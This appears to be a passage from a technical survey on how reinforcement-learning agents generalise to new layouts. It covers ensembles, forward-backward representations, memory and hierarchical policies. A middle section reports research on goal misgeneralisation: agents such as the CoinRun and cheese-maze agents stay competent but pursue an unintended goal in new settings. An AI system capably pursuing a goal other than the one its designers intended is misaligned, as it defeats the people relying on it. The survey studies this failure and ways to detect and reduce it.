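Nobody can calculate the true posterior for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a small group of policies. Their algorithm, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), works as follows:

1. Draw four sets of levels at random from the training levels, with repeats allowed, so that each set leaves some levels out.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
3. Form a combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
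4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.

If one policy puts 90 per cent on "right" and another puts 90 per cent on "up", the combined policy gives each 50 per cent. It still acts decisively where the policies agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can do almost as badly as acting completely at random, since the agent then also takes wrong turns where it knows the way.

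LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which agents usually do much worse on new levels. With 200 training levels, it scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than an untrained policy's, while LEEP's did not. Four policies trained separately, without LEEP's penalty for disagreement, beat PPO but not LEEP, so the penalty appears to help.

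Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation because it uses so few samples from the posterior. Its policies also have no memory, so they can hedge between two possible door locations but can't rule one out after walking into a wall there.

### Forward-backward representations

An agent may also train in many layouts without any sign of which one it is in. The problem this causes is clear in forward-backward (FB) representations, a type of behaviour foundation model. Such models train without rewards and can then attempt any task someone specifies.

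FB learns the successor measure, which describes where a policy will spend its time. For a policy π that starts in state s with action a,

M^π(s, a, x) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_{t+1} = x | s, a, π)

is the discounted number of future visits to state x. The value of an action under any reward r is then a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = Σ_x r(x) M^π(s, a, x).

An agent that knows M can therefore evaluate a new task without further learning. A full table of M would be far too large, so FB approximates it as a product of two vectors, a low-rank factorisation that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares with other approaches:

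M^{π_z}(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x).

Here ρ(x) is how often x occurs in the recordings, and z is a task vector that selects one policy from a family. Substituting the expression above into the formula for Q gives F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = Σ_x ρ(x) r(x) B(x). To perform a task, the agent calculates z_r from some states labelled with their rewards, then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. If the only reward is at a goal g, z_r points in the direction of B(g). Training needs no rewards and uses a temporal-difference rule like the one for TD-Aug's model of later states.

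### Why mixed layouts interfere

The successor measure depends on the walls, but neither F nor B receives them as input. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that FB trained on recordings from several layouts averages the layouts' futures.

In the two-room grid, suppose that half the recordings come from each layout and the agent sees only positions. A step right from S then succeeds in half the recorded attempts. Nothing in the input separates the two layouts, so the agent in effect learns about a single world in which the step works half the time. In that world, it takes two attempts on average to enter the bottom door and one more step to reach G, for a total of 3 steps, compared with 7 by the top route. The agent therefore keeps trying to step right, which gets it to G in 2 steps in B but never in A. It learns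 nothing from a failed attempt because it mistakenly treats the door's position as random at every step, although the door stays in one place for the whole episode.

With more layouts, the averaged policy may suit none of them. Bobrin and colleagues tested FB in a randomised four-room grid where the agent sees only its coordinates, and found that the agent tried to walk through obstacles. Even in its training layouts, it reached only 25 per cent of goals, compared with 18 per cent for random actions.

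They also prove a bound on regret, the gap in value between the best policy and the agent's:

expected regret ≤ (3R / (1 − γ)) (ε_k + Δ).

R is the largest possible reward, ε_k is the largest error that the best possible F and B would make in any of the k environments, and Δ is the extra error from finite data and imperfect training. Adding an environment can't reduce ε_k or tighten this part of the bound, because the same F and B must then fit more environments.

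The upper bound does not prove that more layouts make FB worse, because the actual regret may be far below it. Extra environments can also bring more data, which may shrink Δ, and Bobrin and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle the net effect. If rewards lie between 0 and R, regret already can't exceed R / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the two errors add up to less than a third. Both errors are also measured on the k environments, so the bound gives no guarantee for a layout outside that collection.

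### Belief-FB and Rotation-FB

Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, Belief-FB, first works out which layout the agent is in.

1. A transformer takes a set of recorded steps (s, a, s′) from one episode, ignoring their order, and outputs a context vector h. It learns by using h, s and a to predict s′, so it needs no labels for the layouts.
2. FB then trains as before, except that F receives h as well as z. B stays the same for all layouts, because giving it h as well made the results worse.
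3. In a new layout, a random policy wanders for one trajectory. The transformer turns this into h, and the agent acts with h and the task vector fixed.

Rotation-FB also changes how training picks task vectors. It draws z from a cone around h, so different layouts get different regions of the space, whereas FB draws z from all directions and the same z has to serve every layout. In the regret bound, ε_k then depends on the largest number of environments in any one cone instead of the total. The proof assumes that each cone has its own parameters, which a single shared network does not strictly satisfy.

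Agents in both maze tasks below see only their coordinates. Bobrin and colleagues trained them on recordings from 30 layouts and tested them on 20 new ones. In the four-room task, the score is the success rate.

| Method | Four rooms, seen | Four rooms, new | Point maze, seen | Point maze, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
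| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| FB with a label for each layout | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The agent with labels did best in familiar layouts but only slightly better than random actions in new ones. A label lets the network look up what it has memorised about a layout, but a new label carries no information about where the walls are, whereas a context vector inferred from movement carries some. In a separate task where wind pushes a simulated Ant, the inferred vectors formed a circle that matched the wind's direction, including directions missing from training.

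The comparison with FB and HILP is less even, because those methods can't use the exploratory trajectory, so some of the gain over them comes simply from having information about the new layout. Scores were poor when the trajectory was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps and levelled off beyond that. Belief-FB also improved as the number of training layouts rose to about 25, which fits the case for more varied training, but the baselines stayed close to random.

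Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found the same collapse when they shuffled a grid's cells to make new environments. Behaviour foundation models adapted to new rewards in one fixed grid but failed once training included several grids. Adding a context estimate, which the agent updates at every step from its history, restored their ability to adapt.

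In their test on a simulated humanoid that copies recorded human movements, however, an averaged policy trained across many winds and strengths of gravity did worse under familiar conditions than a specialised one trained without such variation. Its average joint error was 132.7, compared with 117.2. Under unfamiliar wind and gravity, the averaged policy did much better, with an error of 151.6 compared with 194.7. Inferring the context reduced the averaged policy's error to 121.5 under familiar conditions and 145.9 under unfamiliar ones.

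### Agents that remember

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, give FB a memory instead of a separate exploration phase. They find that incomplete observations cause errors in estimating the agent's state when F and the policy receive them, which makes predictions of what will follow wrong too. Incomplete observations also cause errors in identifying the task when B receives them, because they don't show which states earned the reward. Their version, FB-M, adds a recurrent network to each of F, B and the policy to compress recent observations and actions into a summary. They trained these networks on 32-step sequences.

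The table shows each body's average score across four tasks after a change in mass and damping that the agent isn't told about. Training used 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values.

| Body | FB, tested at 1.0 | FB-M, tested at 1.0 | FB, tested at 2.0 | FB-M, tested at 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah | 476 | 453 | 369 | 586 |
| Quadruped | 551 | 767 | 333 | 704 |
| Walker | 637 | 635 | 316 | 478 |

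Memory helped most outside the training range. Between the training values, ordinary FB was already adequate for two of the three bodies, perhaps because an averaged policy works reasonably well when the true value is near the average. Averaging fails with two doors, because a policy that aims halfway between them walks into the wall.

Memory doesn't always make up for incomplete observations. When Jeen and colleagues blanked out a fifth of the observations at random, FB-M raised the Quadruped's score from 117 to 673, but the Cheetah's fell from 182 to 173. With noisy observations, the Cheetah did worse with FB-M than with plain FB. The type of memory also mattered, and training collapsed when they used transformers in both F and B.

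None of these tests involved a new layout, which is probably harder to infer. A short history from anywhere can reveal a heavier body because it moves differently at every step, but a moved door affects only the steps beside it, so an agent may have to cross the room to discover it. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random wandering may never reach it. Grigsby and colleagues train a policy that can switch to deliberate exploration, which earns a bonus for reaching new states and for steps that the context model predicted badly. In a small version of their shuffled grid with sparse rewards, a policy that explored in early episodes and exploited in later ones beat the standard one.

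### Whether an exploratory history is still zero-shot

By the standard of Kirk and colleagues, trying the bottom door first is zero-shot because it happens within the scored episode and the wasted step counts against the agent. FB-M's adaptation to a heavier body is zero-shot for the same reason. Belief-FB and Rotation-FB do not meet this standard because they receive a trajectory from the test layout before scoring begins. Bobrin and colleagues call them zero-shot in a weaker sense that is common in work on behaviour foundation models and means only that nobody retrains the agent.

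Giving the agent the layout, without counting the steps needed to discover it, can make a large difference. In the two-room grid, it reduces the average journey from 4.5 steps to 4. In the four-room task, the exploratory trajectory is about as long as an entire episode, so counting its steps would leave no time to reach the goal. Abbasfar and colleagues' planner used far more information still, with 50,000 sampled states.

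Grigsby and colleagues observe that "zero-shot" reinforcement learning, as the term is used for behaviour models, is unsuited by design to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, because the agent needs a large set of reward-labelled data before its first attempt. They describe an alternative from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly. In the k-shot setting, an agent explores for k unscored episodes, and the experimenter scores the next one. Belief-FB's test is close to the k = 1 case, except that a random policy does the exploring.

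These methods are still worth separating from ones that retrain. Kirk and colleagues point out that checking a policy for safety takes substantial resources and that every update may require another check. An agent that adapts through a context vector or a memory keeps the same weights, although a check would have to cover its behavior after many different histories. Whether an agent has time to explore first depends on the job. A robot that will work in one building for months can easily spend a few minutes looking around, while one with a single attempt at an unfamiliar building has to learn the layout on the way.

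## Agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal

An agent that has learned where the walls are can still fail by heading for the wrong place. Its success rate is then zero, the same as that of an agent that gets stuck in a corner. For example, HIQL and CRL scored zero in Abbasfar and colleagues' new mazes, but those scores don't show whether the agents headed for the wrong place or got stuck.

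Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. In training, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it could find out the order by following a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before but followed the partner, which is goal misgeneralisation. It earned far less reward this way than it would have by standing still.

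### Defining the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "goal misgeneralisation" when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They define "acts capably" by comparing how probable the agent's path is under two models. The first is a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal, and the second is a mixture of "devices", which are rules for choosing actions without a goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and its path is more probable under the first model.

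In a test in a small gridworld, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition never specifies how low "low reward" is.

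Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal, meaning that it could do so with a little extra tuning. If walls have moved and an agent ends up in the wrong room because it can't find a way into the right one, this is a capability failure, even if its path looks purposeful. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

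### Coins and cheese

Most of the agents in this literature were trained on one fixed goal, such as reaching a coin, and had no input specifying the goal, so they are not goal-conditioned.

In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

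The researchers made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet its value estimates were highest just before the wall, so the policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals.

An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the region where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

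How many training examples must distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training mazes that did this. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10 per cent of the mazes to do so when the wrong goal was a corner, but only 1 per cent when it was a dish that usually held the cheese. The agents that failed still scored well on the wrong goal, so they were not simply incompetent.

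Agents can keep pursuing the wrong goal partly because doing so may barely lower their average return in training. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in only 1 per cent of levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may stop before correcting so small a loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return, although this also failed in some tasks when levels that distinguished the goals were too rare to find. All these agents trained on large numbers of generated mazes, so training on many environments prevents this failure only if the two goals require different behaviour in some of them.

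An agent can also switch between goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents in about 5,000 mazes, focusing on the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from that square, they could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for walking distance, so the agent seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

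### Colour against shape

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in simplified 5×5 mazes and found a more complicated explanation. They reproduced the preference for the gem over a red line, but many agents chose the line when it was green. The agents' training differed only in the random seed.

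The agent receives its picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent that has learned to detect the yellow line in the red channel can't easily see a green line, so it heads for the gem. One that relies on the green channel can see both objects. Training doesn't settle which channel to use. The channel an agent seemed to rely on explained about 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line, so other factors also mattered.

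### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict such preferences from the goals an agent has trained on. In each episode, their agents see an overhead picture of a new 8×8 maze. They receive a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step.

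Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible goals. Twelve agents were trained on one goal each. Copies of them were then trained on a second goal, which was red or black. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Another 190 agents had a distractor object in the maze during at least some of their training, bringing the overall total to 298.

For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They added a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals, which made 24 objects and 276 test environments, one for each pair. Every agent played 100 episodes in each environment.

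The agents' choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The preference for shape is the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result with the yellow gem, so which feature agents favour probably depends on the network and on how the objects are drawn.

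Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

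### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is

v = φ · S w,

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table describing how strongly each feature drives learning and how training on one affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

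The method then simulates training on the ten numbers by repeatedly adjusting w to make reaching the training goal more likely. A penalty with weight τ stops the agent from becoming completely certain. Without a distractor, the goal's value settles at 1/τ. A second training stage starts from the w that the first produced.

This explains both patterns. Training on a red cross changes the values of blue and diamonds very little, so the agent keeps any earlier preference for them. If the agent already values red, the red cross's value starts closer to 1/τ, so training can add less to the value of crosses.

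The fitted table also predicts that if w starts at zero and the agent trains fully on a red cross, a blue cross ends up with 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red ring with 25 per cent.

The method has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share. The table below compares its average error with that of simpler alternatives. The error is a KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.

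| Prediction based on | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| The last training goal only | 0.204 |
| All training goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row is a lower bound on the error, because it uses the behaviour that the other methods have to predict. Latent policy gradients close nearly four fifths of the gap between the equal-chances baseline and this bound, and their error rises only slightly, to 0.153, on training histories held out of the fitting. When fitted only to agents with one training goal, the method has an error of 0.185 on agents with two, compared with 0.378 for the baseline.

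The method picked the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases. This fell to 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young left out the episodes that ended at neither object, presumably because doing so adds pairs of objects that the agent seldom pursued. Ignoring the order of training reduces accuracy very little, so either order rarely matters much or the method captures it poorly.

The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent prefers. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one learning algorithm.

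### What carries over to goal-conditioned agents

A goal input removes some of this ambiguity, since the agent no longer has to guess its goal from rewards alone. But the agent may still not learn which feature of the goal matters. OGBench's image-based mazes have coloured floors, so a picture of the goal shows both a place and a floor colour. In training the two always go together. If the floor is repainted, the agent could head for either the place or the colour.

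*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) tested this kind of ambiguity in an agent that follows verbal instructions. The researchers taught it a new word for objects that shared an unfamiliar colour and an unfamiliar shape, then made it choose between the colour and the shape. An agent that had learned only colour words treated the new word as a colour, and so did one that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words.

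An agent may also ignore the goal input if the scene makes it redundant. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested robot models that take camera images and a written instruction. These models learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but they have the same problem. Their training data often paired a scene with only one task. The model π0.5 succeeded 52 per cent of the time without instructions, compared with 97 per cent when it had them. On tasks that shared a single scene, where only the instruction identified the task, removing it cut success to 10 per cent.

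Fang and colleagues then gave π0.5 new instructions in the familiar scenes. It completed the requested task 13 per cent of the time and the old training task 61 per cent of the time, so the success rate alone would have made the robot look less capable than it was.

Agents that train on goals all over a maze, given as coordinates, are less likely to learn the wrong goal. The goal changes while the maze stays the same, so they have to use the coordinates. In Dorn, Alex and Krueger's *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, where the input could specify some goals but not others, agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no clear reason.

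### Telling the two failures apart

A single failed episode isn't enough to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In layout B of the two-room grid, the agent that trained in layout A and sees only positions gets stuck in the top left cell, as though that cell were its goal. But when it starts in the right-hand room, it walks down to G, which shows that it has the right goal and got stuck because it was following the route it learned in layout A.

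In a fuller test, the experimenter puts the requested goal and the suspected alternative on different branches of the new layout, both within reach. The experimenter records which one the agent reaches first, if either, and how long it takes, then swaps them and repeats the test from several starting positions. If the agent takes short routes to the alternative in both locations, it has probably learned the wrong goal. To check the agent's ability, the experimenter can put both objects in the same place. If the agent still can't get there, it also has a capability failure.

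The counts have to be compared with a baseline, because an agent can run into an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. They also found that episodes averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

For a goal-conditioned agent, the experimenter should also keep the start and layout fixed and change only the goal input. If the path stays the same, the agent is ignoring the input. An agent can also have the right goal but fail to carry it out. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), most robot models built on pretrained vision-language models showed the correct intention 80 to 100 per cent of the time but completed far fewer tasks.

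The two failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that giving an agent a better model of its environment should reduce capability failures but can worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A route planner would help the two-room agent find the new door, but would only get the CoinRun agent to the end of the level faster.

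## Whether hierarchy helps: subgoals and reusable skills

A robot that can walk doesn't have to learn to walk again when somebody moves a wall. It only needs a new route. This suggests splitting the agent into a low level, which moves the body to a nearby subgoal, and a high level, which chooses the subgoals. The case for expecting such an agent to transfer runs as follows:

1. Short movements work the same way in every layout.
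2. Only the route, meaning the order of the short movements, depends on the layout.
3. A low-level policy that has learned the short movements in one maze can therefore make them in another.
4. Somebody can replace the high level, or it can recompute the route, when the layout changes.

The second premise is easy to accept for mazes. Abbasfar and colleagues point out that an Ant that can walk in the four compass directions has all the skills it needs for any maze. In the two-room grid, the same four moves solve both layouts, but in a different order for each.

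The other premises can fail. Short movements are not quite the same everywhere, because a step right from S works in layout B but hits a wall in layout A. The low level may have learned to turn at a particular spot rather than wherever a turn is needed. The high level can recompute the route only if it has information about the new walls, which a hierarchy doesn't supply by itself.

### How HIQL learns its two levels

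*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), the hierarchical agent in several of the earlier comparisons, shows how a hierarchy can fail to separate how the agent moves from which route it takes. It derives both levels of its hierarchy from one value function.

1. They train V(s, g) on recorded steps, with the same target and asymmetric regression as HILP.
2. The high-level policy learns to output the state that the recording reached k steps later, s_{t+k}. Each example has the weight exp(β[V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]), where β controls how strongly the policy favours progress. Subgoals that brought the agent much closer to g therefore count most.
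3. The low-level policy learns to copy the recorded action on the way to s_{t+k}, with the weight exp(β[V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})]).

When observations are images, the high-level policy outputs a short vector for the subgoal, so it doesn't have to generate an image. The vector is the value network's internal encoding of the subgoal state.

The benefit comes from comparing states that are further apart. Suppose an agent on a straight line has a goal 100 steps away, and the errors in its learned values have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the true value. By Park and colleagues' formulas, a policy without a hierarchy then has a 44 per cent chance of stepping the wrong way. With subgoals 10 steps ahead, the chance is at most 16 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors at different states are independent. It covers distant goals in a familiar place, so it gives no reason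 to expect better results when the walls are new.

Only the third step uses recorded actions. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the recordings, HIQL still succeeded 89 per cent of the time in a large Ant maze, about the same as with all the actions, though its success rate fell in a larger maze. This could make training on varied environments more practical, because video of many buildings is easier to collect than recordings of a robot's motor commands.

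### Subgoals from the old layout

Both policies learn from V, so both can reflect travel times specific to the training maze. Suppose HIQL trains in layout A with k = 3 and observes only positions. From S, the best state three steps toward G is the door at the top of the middle column. In layout B, the high-level policy still outputs that cell as its subgoal, although the cell is now a wall.

A new high level might not solve the problem. The right subgoal in layout B is the bottom cell of the middle column, one step from S. No recording from layout A contains that cell, so the low level was never trained to reach it. The low level also receives the agent's coordinates, so it can become tied to particular places, as HILP's skills can. This fits the results of Abbasfar and colleagues, in which HIQL failed in new medium point mazes even when a planner guided it.

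The objection is weaker when the agent sees the walls and trains in many layouts, because V can then depend on the walls. After training on 1,000 Procgen mazes, HIQL scored 78 per cent on new ones, while its non-hierarchical counterpart scored 60 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that a high-level policy generalises better because it can attend to the goal's general direction rather than the maze's details.

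### A planner with a map and a low level without one

In *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning*, Christen, Jendele and colleagues (2020) took the argument for hierarchy more literally by strictly limiting the information each level of their agent, HiDe, receives.

| Level | Receives | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | A map of free and blocked cells, the agent's position, the final goal | A subgoal, as a displacement from the agent |
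| Low-level policy | The body's joint positions and speeds, the subgoal | Forces on the joints |

The planner works out how good each cell is from the map. A small network assigns each cell a number p, which should be near 1 for free cells and 0 for walls. The reward r is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and every cell starts with the value v = r. The planner then repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours' values v′:

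v ← max(v, max over neighbours of [r + p(v′ − r)]).

If p is 0.9 in every free cell, a cell d moves from the goal has the value 0.9^d − 1, which is −0.1 at one move and −0.19 at two. This is V\* = γ^d with 1 subtracted. HIQL stores such values in its weights, whereas HiDe calculates them from each map it receives. HiDe's planner then multiplies the values by a learned window around the agent, which estimates how far the agent can get, and picks the best cell inside that window as the subgoal.

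Christen and colleagues compared HiDe with two versions of an earlier agent. In HIRO, from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a high level sets a state for the low level to reach and keeps it for several steps. The low level changes during training, so a subgoal that once led to one place may later lead to another, and HIRO corrects its old records for this before learning from them. HIRO-LR adds the learned representation of Nachum and colleagues and receives a top-down view of the maze. Christen and colleagues also combined a low-level policy trained in an empty arena with RRT, a classical route planner that searches for a path by growing a tree through the free space.

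HiDe, HIRO and HIRO-LR each trained in a single Ant maze, always from the same starting position. They were then tested without further training. The last test used 500 randomly generated mazes with random starts and goals.

| Test | HIRO | HIRO-LR | RRT planner | HiDe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training maze | 68% | 20% | 69% | 87% |
| Start and goal swapped | 0% | 0% | 54% | 79% |
| Maze mirrored | 0% | 0% | 63% | 79% |
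| Maze rotated by 90° | 0% | 0% | 59% | 78% |
| 500 random mazes | 36% | 15% | 79% | 85% |

In a smaller maze, HIRO succeeded 91 per cent of the time and HIRO-LR 83 per cent, but both again scored zero when anything changed. HiDe scored between 84 and 93 per cent with the same changes.

HIRO and HIRO-LR may have scored zero in the mirrored and rotated mazes because they had only practised going one way, rather than because the walls had changed. They also scored zero when the start and goal were swapped and every wall stayed where it had been in training. The test therefore provides little evidence about how new walls alone would affect these agents. The random mazes were easier for them because some journeys were short and had nothing in the way.

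The agents also had different information. HIRO received no map because it could not learn even the training task when given one in preliminary trials. HIRO-LR had a view from above and still failed, as expected after training in a single maze.

The classical planner is a better comparison because it shares HiDe's division of labour but learns nothing about routes. It still succeeded in 54 to 79 per cent of the changed tests, so most of HiDe's advantage over HIRO seems to come from recomputing the route on a map and leaving only movement to the low level. However, the RRT column shows the planner's best version, for which Christen and colleagues tuned a safety margin around the walls by hand and trained the low level from more varied starting postures. Without these changes, it succeeded only 13 per cent of the time in the training maze, mostly because the Ant fell over.

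### Relative subgoals

Christen and colleagues also tried giving HiDe's low level the subgoal's absolute position in the maze instead of a displacement such as "two metres ahead". In the smaller maze, success in training fell only from 94 to 88 per cent. With the start and goal swapped, it fell from 85 to 17 per cent, and in the mirrored maze from 93 to 36 per cent.

The planner had a correct map in both versions, so its information can't explain the drop. The same displacement comes up all over a maze, so practising it in one corridor prepares the agent for the next, whereas the low level has to learn each absolute position separately because it occurs in only one place.

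The learned window matters because the low level gets no information about walls. When Christen and colleagues replaced the learned window with a fixed one of 5×5 cells, success with the start and goal swapped fell to 41 per cent. The learned window tends to keep subgoals away from corners, where the Ant is liable to tip over. Movement near a wall is different, which is an exception to the first premise, and HiDe handles it by having the planner avoid those places.

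Because the two levels shared so little, Christen and colleagues could also combine a planner and a low-level policy that had never trained together. A planner trained with a rolling ball guided the Ant to its goal in the larger maze 72 per cent of the time. Most failures happened at corners, which the planner cut too closely for the Ant. When paired with a humanoid that had learned to walk in an empty arena, the same planner succeeded in 37 per cent of random mazes with few obstacles and 19 per cent of cluttered ones. A subgoal that is easy for one body may be a bad choice for another, so the planner needs some information about the body as well as the maze.

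### Agents that see through a camera

HiDe depends on an accurate map. In *On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization*, Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) tested a hierarchy without one by comparing Director, a hierarchical agent, with DreamerV3, a flat one. Both learn a latent world model from camera images and train their policies on its predictions. Every eight steps, Director's high level sets a new goal, which is an internal encoding for the low level to reach.

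Cristea-Platon and colleagues trained two agents to control a four-legged robot with a forward-facing camera and touch a green ball in a square box with coloured walls. They then tested both agents in other environments without further training. In the box environments, the ball reappears in a new place after each touch.

| Test | Flat | Hierarchical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training box, 5×5 | 12 balls per episode | 29.5 balls per episode |
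| Larger box, 9×9 | 3 balls per episode | 14 balls per episode |
| L-shaped maze | 90% | 100% |
| S-shaped maze | 0% | 60% |

The hierarchical agent was already far ahead when tested in the training box, where the walls had not changed. During training, both agents received the reward as an input, which gave them the distance to the ball. The researchers replaced it with a constant for the tests. The flat agent had done as well as the hierarchical one in training, but its performance fell much more without this signal, so part of its failure in the S-shaped maze may be unrelated to the corners. Director and DreamerV3 also differ in other ways, such as how long each repeats an action.

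Further training gives more direct evidence about the low level. Cristea-Platon and colleagues continued training the agents on the S-shaped maze until they solved it, and varied which parts of the agents could change.

| What they trained | Steps needed |
| --- | --- |
| Hierarchical agent, high level and world model only | 220,000 |
| Flat agent, all of it | 660,000 |
| Hierarchical agent, all of it | 960,000 |
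| Flat agent, from scratch | 1,560,000 |
| Hierarchical agent, from scratch | 1,920,000 |

The fastest method left the low level unchanged, which supports the third premise, at least for a robot that already walks well. But the hierarchical agent was slower than the flat one when every part of it could change, so hierarchy saved time only because the researchers knew to keep the low level fixed. The new layout also affected more than the choice of route, since the world model had to learn about corners and new wall colours.

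### A route found by exploring

If the agent has neither a map nor time for retraining, it can build its own map. Gothoskar, Lázaro-Gredilla and George (2020), in *From proprioception to long-horizon planning in novel environments*, gave an Ant three levels:

- The lowest consists of four policies, one for walking in each compass direction. They receive only the state of the body. Each took 400,000 steps to train.
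- The middle level has learned how far each policy moves the Ant in three steps. It uses these predictions to choose which policy to run on the way to a nearby point.
- The top level keeps a graph of points one unit apart. When the Ant gets from one point to another, it records a connection, and when the Ant tries and fails, it marks that connection as blocked.

In a new maze, the Ant repeatedly heads for the nearest point it hasn't visited. Once it has explored the maze, the researchers reveal the goal, and the top level finds a path to it on the graph. In layout B of the two-room grid, an agent like this would try the top of the middle column, mark it as blocked, and later find the gap at the bottom.

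| Maze | Steps to explore | Steps to reach the goal afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 20,705 | 209 |
| Skull | 30,847 | 230 |
| Complex | 95,831 | 992 |

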